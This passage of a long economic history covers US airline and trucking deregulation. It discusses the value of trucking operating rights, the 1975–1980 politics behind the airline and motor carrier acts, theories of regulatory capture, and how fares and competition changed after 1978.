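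Movers sometimes quote too little to win a customer and then charge more, and Breen thought 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for this. Applying it to the interstate companies' quotations reduces the two gaps to about 15 and 24 percent. He was not sure the allowance was necessary, because several companies offered binding estimates for Maryland moves, which the Commission prohibited for interstate moves.

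Breen estimated that regulation cost families at least $240 million a year, out of the $1.2 billion they spent on interstate moves. The estimate assumes that moves of one distance from two starting points represent the whole country and that service was equally good on both kinds of move, which he admitted he could not be sure of.

Maryland movers and poultry truckers were free of both entry control and joint pricing, so neither comparison can show how much of the saving came from letting in new companies and how much from letting existing ones cut their prices.

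### What operating rights sold for

An applicant for operating rights paid the Commission only a small fee but, by the late 1970s, often spent at least $10,000 on lawyers. If anyone could have obtained a useful right this way, no trucker would have paid another much more than $10,000 for one. Kafoglis, an economist at the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, showed in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977) that truckers regularly paid much more.

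Suppose a trucker pays $200,000 for an operating right and wants a 10 percent return. The right must bring in $20,000 a year in rent, which is income beyond what he needs to cover fuel, wages and a normal return on the cost of his trucks. If he expects Congress to open the industry after ten years and make the right worthless, he needs about $32,500 a year to recover his money with the same return.

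Associated Transport valued its operating rights at $976,000 in its accounts and sold them at a public auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. To earn a 10 percent return, the buyers needed the rights to bring in about $2 million a year. The Commission released figures on 43 rights that truckers had resold between 1967 and 1971 without any trucks or buildings. The sellers had paid a total of $776,800 for these rights and received $3,844,100. They had held them for about ten years on average, so the value had grown by 17 percent a year, or 13 percent after inflation. Some sellers gained nothing, including one that had paid $14,000 and got the same amount back 29 years later.

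A trucker buying an operating right had to give the Commission an estimate of the profit it would have produced in the most recent period. In a 1976 draft paper on who gained from trucking regulation, Moore examined ten of these estimates and found an expected return of 35 percent on the purchase price. Kafoglis thought the figure gave too much weight to short-term conditions. If it was even roughly right, either buyers considered the rights very risky or sellers were selling them for less than they were worth.

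The Commission argued that these prices did not raise freight rates, because truckers could not include the cost of their rights in the assets on which they were entitled to a return. That is true, but Kafoglis thought the Commission had cause and effect backwards, because rates were already high enough to yield extra profit and truckers paid for rights to get it. The Commission's accountants had noticed in 1972 that rights tended to gain value but said they were "undecided as to the underlying cause".

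### Risk, routes and goodwill

Kamerschen and Paul (1978) argued in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking* that Kafoglis had claimed too much. They cited studies showing that trucking profits varied more than those of most unregulated industries, so investors would demand a higher return. The figures came from filings that rate bureaus had made to justify higher rates. Even if they are correct, they do not explain the price of a right. If profits are just high enough to compensate for the risk, a trucker has no reason to pay extra for permission to earn them. Greater risk also implies a larger rent for a right of the same price, because a buyer who pays $200,000 needs $30,000 a year to earn a 15 percent return but only $20,000 to earn 10 percent.

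Their criticism of the sample was stronger. A substantial number of Associated Transport's rights attracted no bids, and the 43 resales leave out rights that nobody wanted, so estimates based on the rights that sold would overstate the total value of all operating rights. They also pointed out that a lasting monopoly should raise the value of a right once, when buyers recognise it, and so cannot explain why values kept growing. Kafoglis admitted that he had no obvious answer.

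Kamerschen and Paul also objected that many rights brought no monopoly. One company paid $1.6 million for routes from New York to Baltimore, Washington and several cities in Virginia, although dozens of truckers already served New York and Baltimore. They thought such a right could be valuable because it fitted the buyer's network and helped fill its trucks. This is plausible, and Kafoglis also thought buyers were paying partly for a way around inflexible routes. But truckers had to buy this convenience only because the Commission would not readily let them extend their own routes, so the price still reflects entry control, though it may overstate how much extra customers paid.

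Some of the price may also have been for goodwill, the value of customers who are used to dealing with a company. Kamerschen and Paul noted that the price of a McDonald's franchise rose from $950 in 1956 to about $200,000 in 1975 without any entry control. But a franchise includes a famous name and a way of running a restaurant, while an operating right was only permission to carry certain goods between certain places. Kafoglis allowed for some goodwill but thought it insignificant. The 43 resales included no other assets, but the seller's customers may have stayed with the buyer, so we can't tell exactly how much of the price was for goodwill.

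Share prices provide a check that does not depend on any particular sale of operating rights. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, studied how trucking companies' share prices reacted to announcements about deregulation. The falls implied a loss of expected profits worth 8 to 19 percent of the companies' total value. Investors evidently believed that owners were receiving at least some of the rents.

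The rent earned by owners of operating rights seems small beside the fall in poultry rates. In 1974 the truckers' trade association put the price of these rights at about 15 to 20 percent of the yearly revenue they produced. That implies a yearly rent of 1.5 to 2 percent of revenue at a 10 percent return, or 5 to 7 percent at Moore's 35 percent return. By comparison, exemption lowered poultry rates by 19 to 36 percent. These figures cover different freight, so we cannot simply subtract one from the other, but higher costs probably absorbed most of what shippers overpaid.

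Census figures for 1963 support this. Exempt farm haulers took in 35 cents a mile and spent 32, while a group of small regulated truckers took in 51 cents and spent 48, so each was left with 3 cents. Some of the regulated truckers' extra cost must have come from harder work, such as handling small shipments. Detours, legal fees and higher wages probably added to it. Moore reports that before 1980 regulated truckers paid union members about 50 percent more than comparable workers earned in other industries.

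A trucker who had recently bought an operating right at the full market price might have earned only an ordinary return, because the rent had gone to the seller. He would still lose what he had paid if Congress opened the industry, so he had as much reason to oppose reform as a trucker who had received his rights for free in 1935.

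## How Congress came to open both industries, 1975–1980

Trunk airlines with good routes and truckers with valuable operating rights had good reason to defend entry control, and for decades they succeeded. Their critics already had evidence before the mid-1970s. Levine wrote in 1976 that people had proposed major changes to airline regulation as early as 1951, but that Congress had only recently shown much interest. Between 1977 and 1980, Congress opened air cargo, then passenger airlines, then trucking.

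### Kennedy's hearings

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on administrative practice and was looking for an issue. He asked Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, for ideas. Breyer suggested studying how agencies regulated industries, starting with the Board, according to the Harvard teaching case *Senator Kennedy and the Civil Aeronautics Board* (Simon 1977). Breyer wanted to build a solid case for deregulation and make the public notice it, so he gave each session of the hearings a theme, planned the order of the witnesses and prepared the questions. Ascik traces the hearings to a more immediate cause, the Board's guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic.

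The first volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975) covers sessions from February 6 to March 21, 1975. Kennedy (1976), in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, counted ten days of hearings and 72 witnesses. His staff also sent long questionnaires to the Board and each airline. The committee eventually printed 2,478 pages, plus five volumes of appendices.

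John Barnum, the acting secretary of transportation, was the first executive-branch witness to argue for deregulation. In a talk published as FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998), he recalled that he and Breyer had worked out Kennedy's questions and his own answers the night before. When Kennedy began to quibble with an answer, Breyer whispered, "That's the right answer, Senator. Ask the next question." The hearings were more a planned case for deregulation than an open inquiry. That does not make their evidence wrong, but it helps explain why the hearings had more effect than the academic studies.

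The Board's own decisions also strengthened the case for opening the airline industry. It studied World Airways' 1967 application for cheap coast-to-coast flights for six and a half years, then dismissed it because the record was "stale". Continental waited eight years for a route between San Diego and Denver and got it only because a court told the Board to grant it. Barnum added that by 1975, agreements to limit flights covered 29 percent of the three largest airlines' passenger traffic. In January 1975, the Board suspended discount fares that American, United and TWA wanted to offer.

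Barnum's own reasons came from helping to combine six bankrupt northeastern railroads into one company, Conrail. He blamed much of their failure on regulation that treated them as public utilities. Congress was preparing to spend billions of dollars on the rescue. Its transportation leaders saw that the airlines were losing money too and did not want "a Penn Central with wings".

### Ford's bill and the Board's change of mind

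President Ford personally approved Barnum's appearance after some debate in the White House. He worried about offending his old friend Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee and would normally have handled the subject. In April 1975 Ford appointed John Robson to lead the Board. Ford (1975), in *Remarks at the Swearing In of John E. Robson as Chairman*, praised the airlines but asked for the most efficient service at the lowest possible cost. That October his administration sent Congress a bill that would have made competition one of the Board's main goals and gradually given airlines more freedom over fares and routes.

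The Board set up its own review after the Kennedy hearings, and the reviewers recommended deregulation. In April 1976 all of the Board's members endorsed it. Robson, writing in Regulation (1998), called this the turning point because the Board was the first regulatory agency to admit that its own system was fundamentally deficient. He thought the Board's reputation for expertise made the announcement politically powerful.

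He was more cautious at the time. That month, according to Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily History*, he said that Congress should substantially reduce the Board's control of entry, exit and prices, but that Ford's bill proposed "too much change in too short a time". The Board was asking Congress to reduce its role, but not yet to abolish it. Even so, the airlines could no longer cite the regulator's expert judgment against reform.

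### Why air cargo came first

Federal Express carried packages overnight in small jets under the exemption that let commuter airlines fly small aircraft without a certificate, so it could choose its own routes and rates. It sorted every package in Memphis before flying it on to its destination. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Public Works and Transportation's *To Broaden the Power of the Civil Aeronautics Board to Grant Relief* (1976), Barnum said the company had grown in about four years from serving fewer than two dozen communities to serving more than 75 airports. It had about 2,000 employees and took in roughly $100 million a year, and its planes flew nearly 90 percent full by weight.

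Federal Express's busiest routes soon had too much freight for one small jet, so the company flew two side by side to the same city. It asked the Board for permission to use one larger jet instead. The Board refused in December 1975, giving as one reason that it lacked the power to agree. It read court decisions as ruling out exemptions for large cargo operations with large aircraft, and the certificated airlines had already defeated the Board in court in 1956 over its exemption for supplemental carriers. Federal Express could have applied for a certificate, but that would have meant years of hearings and restrictions on where it flew.

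This case was easy to understand without studying fares. The rule made a successful company burn extra fuel soon after an energy crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration would have checked the larger plane's safety anyway. Fred Smith, the company's founder, organised a campaign to send postcards to Congress, and some members introduced a bill to let the Board grant the exemption.

Barnum wanted Federal Express to have its larger planes but opposed the bill because it would help only one company. He argued that if Federal Express could choose its cities and rates, its competitors should be able to as well. He asked Congress to free all air cargo and suggested that it require applicants to prove fitness, or perhaps only to register and show that they had insurance.

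He had good evidence from the regulated part of the business. Only two all-cargo airlines still operated domestically, and the larger, Flying Tiger, had not made a domestic profit for years. The Board had kept freight rates high to protect them, which left much of the cargo space on passenger planes empty. Meanwhile, freight on the unregulated commuter airlines was growing by more than 30 percent a year, and about 300 freight forwarders were doing well under nearly free entry.

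Opponents feared that a large airline would price below cost until its competitors failed, then raise rates. Barnum replied that the higher rates would attract new competitors, so the airline could never recover its losses. Passenger airlines with empty cargo holds could respond especially quickly.

Flying Tiger was the main political obstacle to deregulating air cargo. Barnum recalled spending the night before a hearing at a Washington hotel, trying and failing to persuade the airline's executives that deregulation was in their interest. When Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, it gave existing carriers grandfather rights and a head start of about a year. After that, a newcomer had to prove only that it was fit, willing and able. The head start gave Flying Tiger something in return for the protection it was losing. Cargo was also easier to deregulate than passenger service because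 it had few established airlines and no small-town passengers who feared losing their flights.

### The arguments over passenger airlines

Most trunk airlines, their lenders and the airline unions opposed the passenger bill that Kennedy and Cannon sponsored in 1977. Southwest, consumer groups and many economists supported it. Ford and his successor, Jimmy Carter, both favoured reform.

The airlines had damaged their credibility with earlier predictions. In 1974 the head of their trade association said a bill to loosen charter rules would be "the beginning of the end" of the country's air transportation system. Congress did not pass the bill, but the Board loosened the rules anyway, and Cannon later pointed out that United had benefited most. In 1975 the association told Kennedy that his proposals would eliminate 272 nonstop trunk routes and 826 subsidised local ones, and raise subsidies from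 $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, airline officials testified that Eastern, Pan American and TWA would be insolvent within months.

The airlines began to disagree about deregulation. In September 1976 United blamed the Board for its instability and said it did not fear deregulation. Robert Six of Continental was an early convert, and Pan American hoped to gain the domestic routes that the Board had long denied it. Northwest could expect to do well under either system because it broke even with 43 percent of its seats filled, while United needed 59 percent.

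Albert Casey, American's president, told the 1977 forum that five large insurance companies, which had once financed at least 85 percent of American aircraft, would not invest while Congress might change the rules. American needed $2.5 billion over eight years for new planes and $1.4 billion more to meet noise limits. His directors had also questioned a twenty-year airport lease because they could not be sure the airline would still be serving that city. Robson answered that regulation had not made airlines attractive to investors either, since few had raised any private money between 1969 and 1975. Casey admitted that American had raised money that spring from 43 smaller insurers.

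Casey also predicted that free competition would waste a billion gallons of fuel in its first year, as airlines crowded onto the same routes. Robson thought this assumed that all airline managers were fools. He said that anyone may open a drugstore on any corner, but people do so only where they expect to make money. Lamar Muse of Southwest added that an airline would enter a route only with a lower fare that attracted new passengers, and that many of his own passengers would otherwise have driven.

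Edwin Colodny of Allegheny worried about which airlines would survive, and he wanted to bar American, United, Delta and Northwest, which had little debt and plenty of cash, from adding routes for at least five years. Casey had just joked that American would "whip Allegheny" first. Kennedy replied that small airlines usually competed well, and his bill gave them a temporary advantage. In 1977 he and his colleagues could only guess whether Colodny was right. If he was, the new law would let the large airlines keep small ones from growing, as the Board had done.

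The unions expected new airlines with lower-paid, non-union staff to take their members' jobs. A representative of the Machinists' union said the union accepted responsible reform but thought this bill would create havoc, and wanted job protection if Congress passed it. Robson said more people would fly and airlines would need more workers. His forecast was reasonable for the industry as a whole, but it offered little reassurance to workers whose own airline might fail.

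Opponents also said that airlines under pressure to cut costs would skimp on maintenance. GAO had found little sign that economic regulation made flying safer, but Barnum acknowledged that nobody could prove in advance that competition would not make it more dangerous.

The reformers disagreed about where to start. Barnum wanted to free entry first and thought lower prices would follow. Carter's transportation secretary, Adams, told the Senate in April 1977 that Congress had to free entry and fares together. If airlines could raise fares but nobody could enter, passengers would pay more. If airlines could enter but not cut fares, they would fly many half-empty planes on the busy routes, as they had under the Board. Adams also wanted a slower transition than the bill provided. He agreed with Cannon that "total deregulation" would be chaotic, and he would have automatically allowed fare cuts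 of only about 20 percent.

### Kahn opens routes without a new law

Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist whom Carter chose to chair the Board in 1977, denied in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that deregulation began with the 1978 law. Under Kahn, the Board began using its existing powers to let airlines in.

In October 1977 the Civil Aeronautics Board opened a case on low-fare routes between California and Nevada. Its *Order Regarding California-Nevada Low-Fare Route Proceeding* (1978) lists eleven applicants, including eight of the ten trunk airlines. American and Delta applied even though they opposed deregulation in Washington. An airline could want the Board to keep protecting it and still want a route that its competitors might otherwise get.

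When several airlines applied for a route, the Board had traditionally picked one or two. In 1978 it began giving certificates to every fit applicant and letting each decide whether to fly. This made the long comparative hearings largely unnecessary, because granting one application no longer meant refusing another. The Board did this for routes from Chicago's Midway airport, where Southwest had applied to serve fourteen cities and the Board had at first agreed to consider only six.

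Some opponents of the bill now argued that Congress could leave reform to the Board. Barnum called this a diversion, because the statute and decades of court decisions limited what Robson and Kahn could do. An airline could sue, arguing that the public convenience and necessity did not require ten competitors on one route, and a later president could appoint Board members who agreed with the airline.

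Kahn's grants also gave the trunks less reason to block the bill. If it failed, they would face new competitors anyway and would still need the Board's permission to change fares, leave unprofitable routes or enter other airlines' markets. The Senate passed its bill in April 1978 by 83 votes to 9, the House passed its version in September by 363 to 8, and Carter signed the final law on October 24.

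### The Commission moves before Congress does

The trucking companies and the Teamsters, the union that represented most of their drivers, were stronger opponents, with businesses and members in nearly every congressional district. The companies argued that small towns would lose service and that their operating rights, which many had bought or borrowed against, would become worthless. The Teamsters feared that non-union truckers would undercut their wages. Manufacturers, retailers and farm groups supported reform because they paid the freight bills. Airline reform had mostly lacked this kind of organised support from customers.

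The Interstate Commerce Commission began to change under its chairman Daniel O'Neal. In 1978 it restricted protests by truckers who had not carried or sought the traffic in question, and ruled that companies hauling their own goods could seek permission to carry other people's freight on the way home. In 1979 it agreed to consider an applicant's lower rates, which it had refused to do since 1937. Carter then appointed several commissioners who favoured competition, and in 1980 he made one of them, the economist Darius Gaskins, chairman.

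The truckers now needed a law as well, partly to stop the Commission from going further. Their influence shows in the *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (1980), in which Congress wrote that the Commission "should not attempt to go beyond the powers vested in it". The Act also barred the Commission from deciding through general rules that the public needed more truckers of a particular kind, and required it to make that finding separately for each application.

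Some opponents tried to stop the trucking bill illegally. In 1982 a federal jury convicted the Teamsters' president, Roy Williams, and four other men of conspiring to bribe Senator Cannon by offering him a good price on land in Las Vegas. Prosecutors never charged Cannon, who had sponsored the bill and steered it through the Senate. According to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 990*, the House passed its version 367 to 13. Carter signed the law on July 1, 1980. The Trucker, a trade publication, quotes him as saying it would remove "45 years of excessive and inflationary Government restrictions and redtape".

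### What the two laws changed

The trucking law followed the airline law in several ways, but it left much more of the old system in place.

| | Airlines, 1978 | Trucking, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Need test | Service had to be "consistent with" public convenience and necessity; until then, the public had to require it | Supporters had to show a "useful public purpose, responsive to a public demand or need" |
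| Burden of proof | Applicant proved fitness; opponents had to prove the service inconsistent with public convenience and necessity | Applicant proved fitness and supporters showed demand; objectors had to prove the rest |
| Who could object | Any interested person | Mainly truckers licensed for the traffic who had carried or sought it in the past year |
| Deadlines | About 11 months for a case with a hearing | 120 days for requests to remove restrictions, with a possible 90 more |
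| Entry on fitness alone | One new route a year for existing airlines, 1979–81; all domestic routes from 1982 | Certain services only, such as freight to towns without regular trucking |
| Prices | Airlines could go 50 percent below or 5 percent above a standard fare; control ended in 1983 | Truckers could change a rate by about 10 percent a year, up or down, without review of its level |
| End of the agency | January 1, 1985 | No date |

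Suppose Prairie Airways, the invented applicant that the Board could have refused in 1941, applies again in late 1979, under the new burden of proof. The two established airlines again testify that their flights are half empty. Under the old law, that evidence could have defeated Prairie. Now the established airlines have to show that a third airline would be inconsistent with the public interest. The U.S. Congress' *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (1978) includes low prices and the encouragement of new airlines in that interest, so empty seats alone would be a weak argument, and from 1982 the established airlines could not make it at all.

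Congress also made it harder to defeat an application by delay. The Board had 90 days to schedule a hearing, dismiss the application or start a simpler procedure. If a case went to a hearing, a first decision was due within another 150 days and a final one within 90 days after that. If the Board missed the last deadline on a domestic route, the first decision took effect automatically.

Automatic entry let an airline choose one new nonstop route each year from 1979 to 1981. The Board had to approve the route within 60 days unless it found the airline unfit. Each established airline could protect one of its own routes a year from this kind of entry. Only airlines that had flown under a certificate throughout the previous year, and the larger intrastate airlines, could use the programme, so a new company had to apply in the ordinary way. In 1977 Adams had warned that a similar clause in the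 Senate bill might become a barrier to new airlines.

Under another clause, if an airline held a certificate for a nonstop route but did not fly it regularly, and no more than one other airline did, the first qualified applicant could get a certificate within 15 days. Airlines had left many certificates unused, so this opened many routes without any argument about whether new service was needed.

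Congress ended the Board's powers in stages. The need test for domestic passenger service expired at the end of 1981, control of fares ended at the start of 1983, and the Board closed two years later. The fitness test remained in force. Congress abolished the economic licence without loosening the safety licences, which had always been separate, and it told the secretary of transportation to report every year on whether the law was affecting safety.

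Congress gave some protection to the people who expected to lose. It provided for subsidies to keep flights to small towns. It also provided for monthly payments to airline workers who lost their jobs or took pay cuts because of the change, but only if it later voted the money. The law also barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of airlines with interstate authority, so California could no longer keep PSA and Air California on separate routes once they held federal certificates.

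In trucking, Congress kept part of the old need test in 1980. The first of the three parts of the Commission's early test, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*, was whether a service would "serve a useful public purpose". Congress kept these words but no longer made the applicant prove that existing truckers could not do the work. It also said that taking business from an existing trucker was not enough, in itself, to justify a refusal. An applicant usually still needed customers to support the application, so The Trucker overstates the change when it says that the 1980 law removed federal entry controls.

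Applicants for some services had to pass only a fitness test. These services included freight for towns that had no regular trucking service or had lost their last railroad, most government freight, and shipments of up to 100 pounds. Within limits, owner-drivers who passed the test could also haul food and farm supplies. Congress gave the Commission 180 days to abolish gateway detours and to set up a quick way of removing other restrictions, such as bans on return loads.

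Joint pricing survived in a weaker form. Rate bureaus kept their antitrust immunity, but from 1984 their members could no longer vote on a trucker's rate for a trip it could handle alone. They could still discuss general increases. Truckers still had to file their rates, and Congress told the Commission to allow revenues that would cover an efficient trucker's costs and a reasonable profit. Congress set no date for ending this protection of truckers' income, as it had for the airlines.

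### Why the established firms lost

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. This happens because each firm has far more at stake than each customer, which is also why passengers stayed away from the Board's hearings. GAO's lowest estimate of the overcharge on air travel, $1.4 billion a year, comes to about $5 for each of the 275 million domestic passengers in 1978, but $140 million for each of the ten trunk airlines.

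Stigler's theory fits the origins of both systems fairly well. The airlines asked for the 1938 law. The truckers had opposed federal regulation until the Supreme Court struck down a law that let them write their own rules against competition. According to an article in the Cato Review of Business & Government, their trade association then changed its position, and Congress passed the 1935 law. The theory explains the end of both systems less well, because the established firms were organised and rich and still lost.

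Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, tried to defend the theory in a 1989 paper, *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*. He argued that regulation can gradually destroy the rent it creates. Companies spend the extra income competing for customers in wasteful ways, and their costs rise until they have little profit left to protect. At that point, politicians lose little industry support by ending the regulation.

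This fits the airlines. They had never kept that $140 million each, because most of it went on extra flights, empty seats and higher labour costs, and in 1974 the industry lost about $100 million. United's change of position also makes sense if protection was no longer worth much to it. But most of the trunk airlines still fought the bill, which suggests they expected to lose something. Their planes had also been half empty for years before 1975.

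Trucking is harder to explain, as Peltzman acknowledged. Truckers were still paying high prices for operating rights in 1976, so they plainly expected the rights to keep producing rent. The Teamsters also had high wages to protect, so both groups still had a great deal to lose when Congress acted.

In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk put more weight on ideas and on the officials who adopted them. Economists of both parties agreed that entry control raised prices. Politicians who needed an answer to inflation or distrusted big government could use that agreement. Reformers then won control of the agencies and began opening the industries on their own, which weakened the companies' position in Congress.

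The sequence in both industries supports this account. Robson, Kahn and O'Neal's Commission began loosening controls before Congress acted. But the case for deregulation can't explain the timing on its own, since Levine had published his first study of California fares in 1965. Inflation, the fuel crisis and the railroad bankruptcies gave politicians a reason to take it up in the 1970s.

Stigler also assumed that customers would stay unorganised, but *My magic carpet ride*, a 2025 draft chapter by the historian Joanna Grisinger, describes young air travellers who organised. In the 1960s the Board let airlines offer large discounts to families, servicemen and young people to fill seats. Bus companies objected that the Board was favouring some travellers over others, and some members of Congress objected that everyone else paid too much. When the Board moved to end the discounts, young travellers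 sent it letters and petitions about fairness and education. These had little effect because they were not part of the formal proceedings through which the Board made its decisions. By 1974 the discounts were gone, and many of the people who had used them joined the calls to abolish the Board.

Unlike most passengers, these travellers had already paid a low fare and could see themselves losing it. PSA and Southwest gave people in California and Texas a similar comparison. However, Grisinger's evidence concerns how travellers came to dislike the Board, and it does not show that they changed votes in Congress. Her account also complicates the idea that the airlines had captured the Board. The Board thought that serving the public meant keeping the airlines healthy, and it both created and ended the discounts for that reason.

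Peltzman's theory therefore explains why some airlines stopped resisting better than it explains why Congress acted. Derthick and Quirk explain more of the outcome in trucking, where the companies and the union never stopped resisting. Their account also depends on the fact that Congress had never defined "public convenience and necessity" in the old laws. That omission let officials who feared competition keep newcomers out for forty years, and it later let two presidents begin admitting newcomers by appointing different officials.

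## Airlines after 1978

In forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications for new trunk airlines and approved none, by GAO's count. By 1984, six years after Congress opened the industry, 47 newcomers had joined the 11 trunks and the dozen or so smaller airlines that already flew scheduled jets.

Few of the new airlines lasted. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose 2014), a review of the research on deregulation, reports that only seven of the airlines that began interstate service by 1984 were still operating in 1990. Only two, including Southwest, survived until the review. Another eighteen independent airlines started between 1993 and 1995, and all but two were gone by 2012.

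Most of the trunks disappeared too. Eastern, Pan American and TWA, which the airline officials had expected to be insolvent within months, eventually failed. Eastern and Pan American closed in 1991, and American bought the bankrupt TWA in 2001. By the end of 2011, American, Delta and United were the only trunks left.

Edwin Colodny of Allegheny was closer to right in 1977, when he feared the strength of American, United, Delta and Northwest. American, United and Delta are the only trunk airlines that survive, and Delta absorbed Northwest. Allegheny, later renamed USAir, outlasted every other local service carrier before merging with American in 2013.

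Passengers still had more choice on a typical route than before, because the surviving airlines began flying one another's routes. Economists measure concentration by squaring each airline's share of traffic and adding the squares, so a route with one airline scores 1 and a route split equally between two scores 0.5. The average for American routes fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, and was about 0.46 in 2008–11. The Heritage Foundation's *Status Report* reports that almost half of all passengers in 1977 flew with an airline that carried at least 70 percent of the traffic on their route, but only 19.5 percent did by 1987.

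Mergers explain part of the rise after 1986. The Board had almost always refused mergers unless one of the airlines was close to bankruptcy, but the Department of Transportation approved eight between 1986 and early 1989. USAir bought Pacific Southwest, and American bought Air California. The low fares of both acquired airlines had helped make the case for deregulation.

Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, estimated how six of these mergers affected travellers. Three left them worse off and three better off. The overall result depended on how much travellers valued the larger airlines' frequent-flyer miles, and if the miles weren't counted, the six mergers together made travellers worse off. They blamed the government's merger policy. The government could have kept that policy strict while leaving entry open.

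### Did deregulation lower fares?

Airline fares fell about as fast before deregulation as after it. After inflation, the average fare per mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before 1978, when the Board still controlled fares for most of the time, and by 2.0 percent a year between 1978 and 1988. Traffic also grew faster before 1978 than after.

A fall in the average fare per mile is weak evidence of deregulation's effect, because fuel prices and aircraft changed over the same years. The average trip also lengthened, from 873 miles in 1979 to 1,067 in 2011. Since a long flight costs less per mile than a short one, the average fare per mile could have fallen even if no route had become cheaper.

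A better comparison is between fares with and without regulation in the same year. Morrison and Winston made this comparison for 1977 in *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), using the fares and schedules that had emerged by 1983 to estimate what airlines would have offered if they had already been free to compete. They concluded that lower fares and better service would have been worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, and that airlines would have earned $2.5 billion a year more.

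In later work they estimated what fares would have been if regulation had continued. They started with the Board's fare formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates as airlines' costs change. Since they thought competition had made airlines more efficient, they raised the formula fare to show what less efficient airlines would have charged. The adjustment grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1978 to 1983 and stayed at 8.7 percent after that. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, they estimated that fares in 2000 were 22 percent below the regulated level.

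Borenstein and Rose repeated the comparison for 2011 without the efficiency adjustment. Actual fares were 26 percent below those given by the formula, which implies that passengers gained about $31 billion that year. They then showed that this result changes easily.

The formula assumes that airlines fill 55 percent of their seats, but in 2011 they filled 83 percent. If four-fifths of a flight's cost doesn't depend on the number of passengers, spreading that cost over 51 percent more passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 percent, which eliminates the whole gain. The formula also gives full coach fares, although regulated airlines already offered some discounts. Richards found in *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?* that average coach fares in 1977 were about 15 percent below the formula.

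The table applies each adjustment separately to the 2011 comparison.

| Adjustment to the regulated fare | Actual fares compared with it |
|---|---|
| None | 26% lower |
| Planes as full as they really were in 2011 | About the same |
| Discounts as large as in 1977 | 13% lower |
| Morrison and Winston's 8.7% for efficiency | 32% lower |

The adjustment for fuller planes probably favors regulation too much, because airlines filled their planes after 1978 largely by selling spare seats cheaply, which they could not do before. But a full plane is less comfortable and harder to book at the last minute, and none of these figures accounts for that lost comfort and convenience.

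Richards also compared fares within bands of distance, which avoids the problem of longer trips. He found little or no saving except from just before the September 2001 attacks through 2005. Mother Jones' *Deregulation May Not Have Lowered Air Fares After All* (2013) described how Phillip Longman and Lina Khan, critics of deregulation, used this result to argue that fares had fallen more slowly without the Board. But a slower fall does not show that regulated fares would have kept falling at the old rate. Deregulation probably lowered the average fare, but estimates of how much depend heavily on assumptions about how the Board would have behaved.

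The gains were uneven. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones, as one would expect, because the Board had kept long-distance fares furthest above cost. Fares stayed higher on routes with little competition and at airports where one airline dominated. In 2011, nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than they would have under the Board's fare formula.

Passengers on the same flight also began to pay very different prices. In 1977 American Airlines introduced cheap fares for people who booked early and stayed at least a week. Airlines soon found that requiring a Saturday night away kept most business travellers from buying the cheap tickets, since they wanted to be home by the weekend. American eventually had some 540,000 published fares, according to the journal Regulation. Holidaymakers gained the most from this pricing, and people who had to travel at short notice often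 paid higher fares.

### How established airlines kept newcomers out

Some economists had expected fares to stay low even on routes with a single airline, because if that airline raised its fares, another could send in a plane, take its customers and leave when fares fell. They called such a market contestable. John Barnum had reasoned similarly about air cargo in 1976.

By the end of the 1980s, research had largely refuted the theory for passenger airlines. Fares were markedly higher on routes with one airline and fell when a second or third entered. In 1987 Michael Levine explained how an airline could use its dominance of an airport to keep competitors out.

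Airlines came to dominate airports by turning them into hubs, where passengers from many cities change planes. An airline that flies from twenty small cities to its hub can carry passengers from all twenty on each flight from the hub to Boston, so it can fill several flights a day. A newcomer that flies only between the hub city and Boston has to fill its planes with local passengers. Few airports have room for two large hubs, so most hub airlines faced little competition at their hubs.

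Morrison and Winston measured this advantage in dollars, using data on 3,593 round trips made on five routes in 1983. They listed the other flights each traveller could have chosen and estimated how strongly each feature affected the choice. In their model, an extra dollar of fare lowers a flight's score by 0.0291, and the airline having a hub at either end of the route raises it by 0.746. A hub was therefore worth 0.746 divided by 0.0291, or about $26 a round trip. A frequent-flyer scheme was worth $32, and being a major airline was worth $16.

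Prairie Airways, the invented applicant, now has a certificate and starts flying from an established airline's hub in 1983. The established airline has all three advantages and charges $200 for a round trip, which just covers its costs. By these estimates, Prairie has to charge about $126 to appeal equally to the average traveller. Even if its costs are a quarter lower, at $150, it loses about $24 on every passenger. The estimates come from only five routes, however. Prairie might still find enough customers among holidaymakers, since someone who flies once a year probably cares little about frequent-flyer miles.

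American started the first large frequent-flyer scheme around 1980. Rewards grew faster than the miles flown, so travellers had good reason to stay with one airline, usually the one with the most flights from home. On business trips, the employer often paid for the ticket while the traveller kept the miles. In the late 1980s, Eastern rewarded passengers more directly, handing them $50 gift cheques as they boarded its shuttle flights.

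Airlines also owned the computer systems that travel agents used to find and book flights. Agents issued more than 80 percent of tickets until the late 1990s, so an airline could win business by listing its own flights first. The government restricted this practice in 1984 and again in 1992. Morrison and Winston found that owning a reservation system did not significantly affect passengers' choice of airline. But in *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry* (1988), the Congressional Budget Office thought the systems, together with hubs and frequent-flyer schemes, had helped large airlines consolidate the industry. The issue faded when passengers began booking online, and the government lifted the restrictions in 2004.

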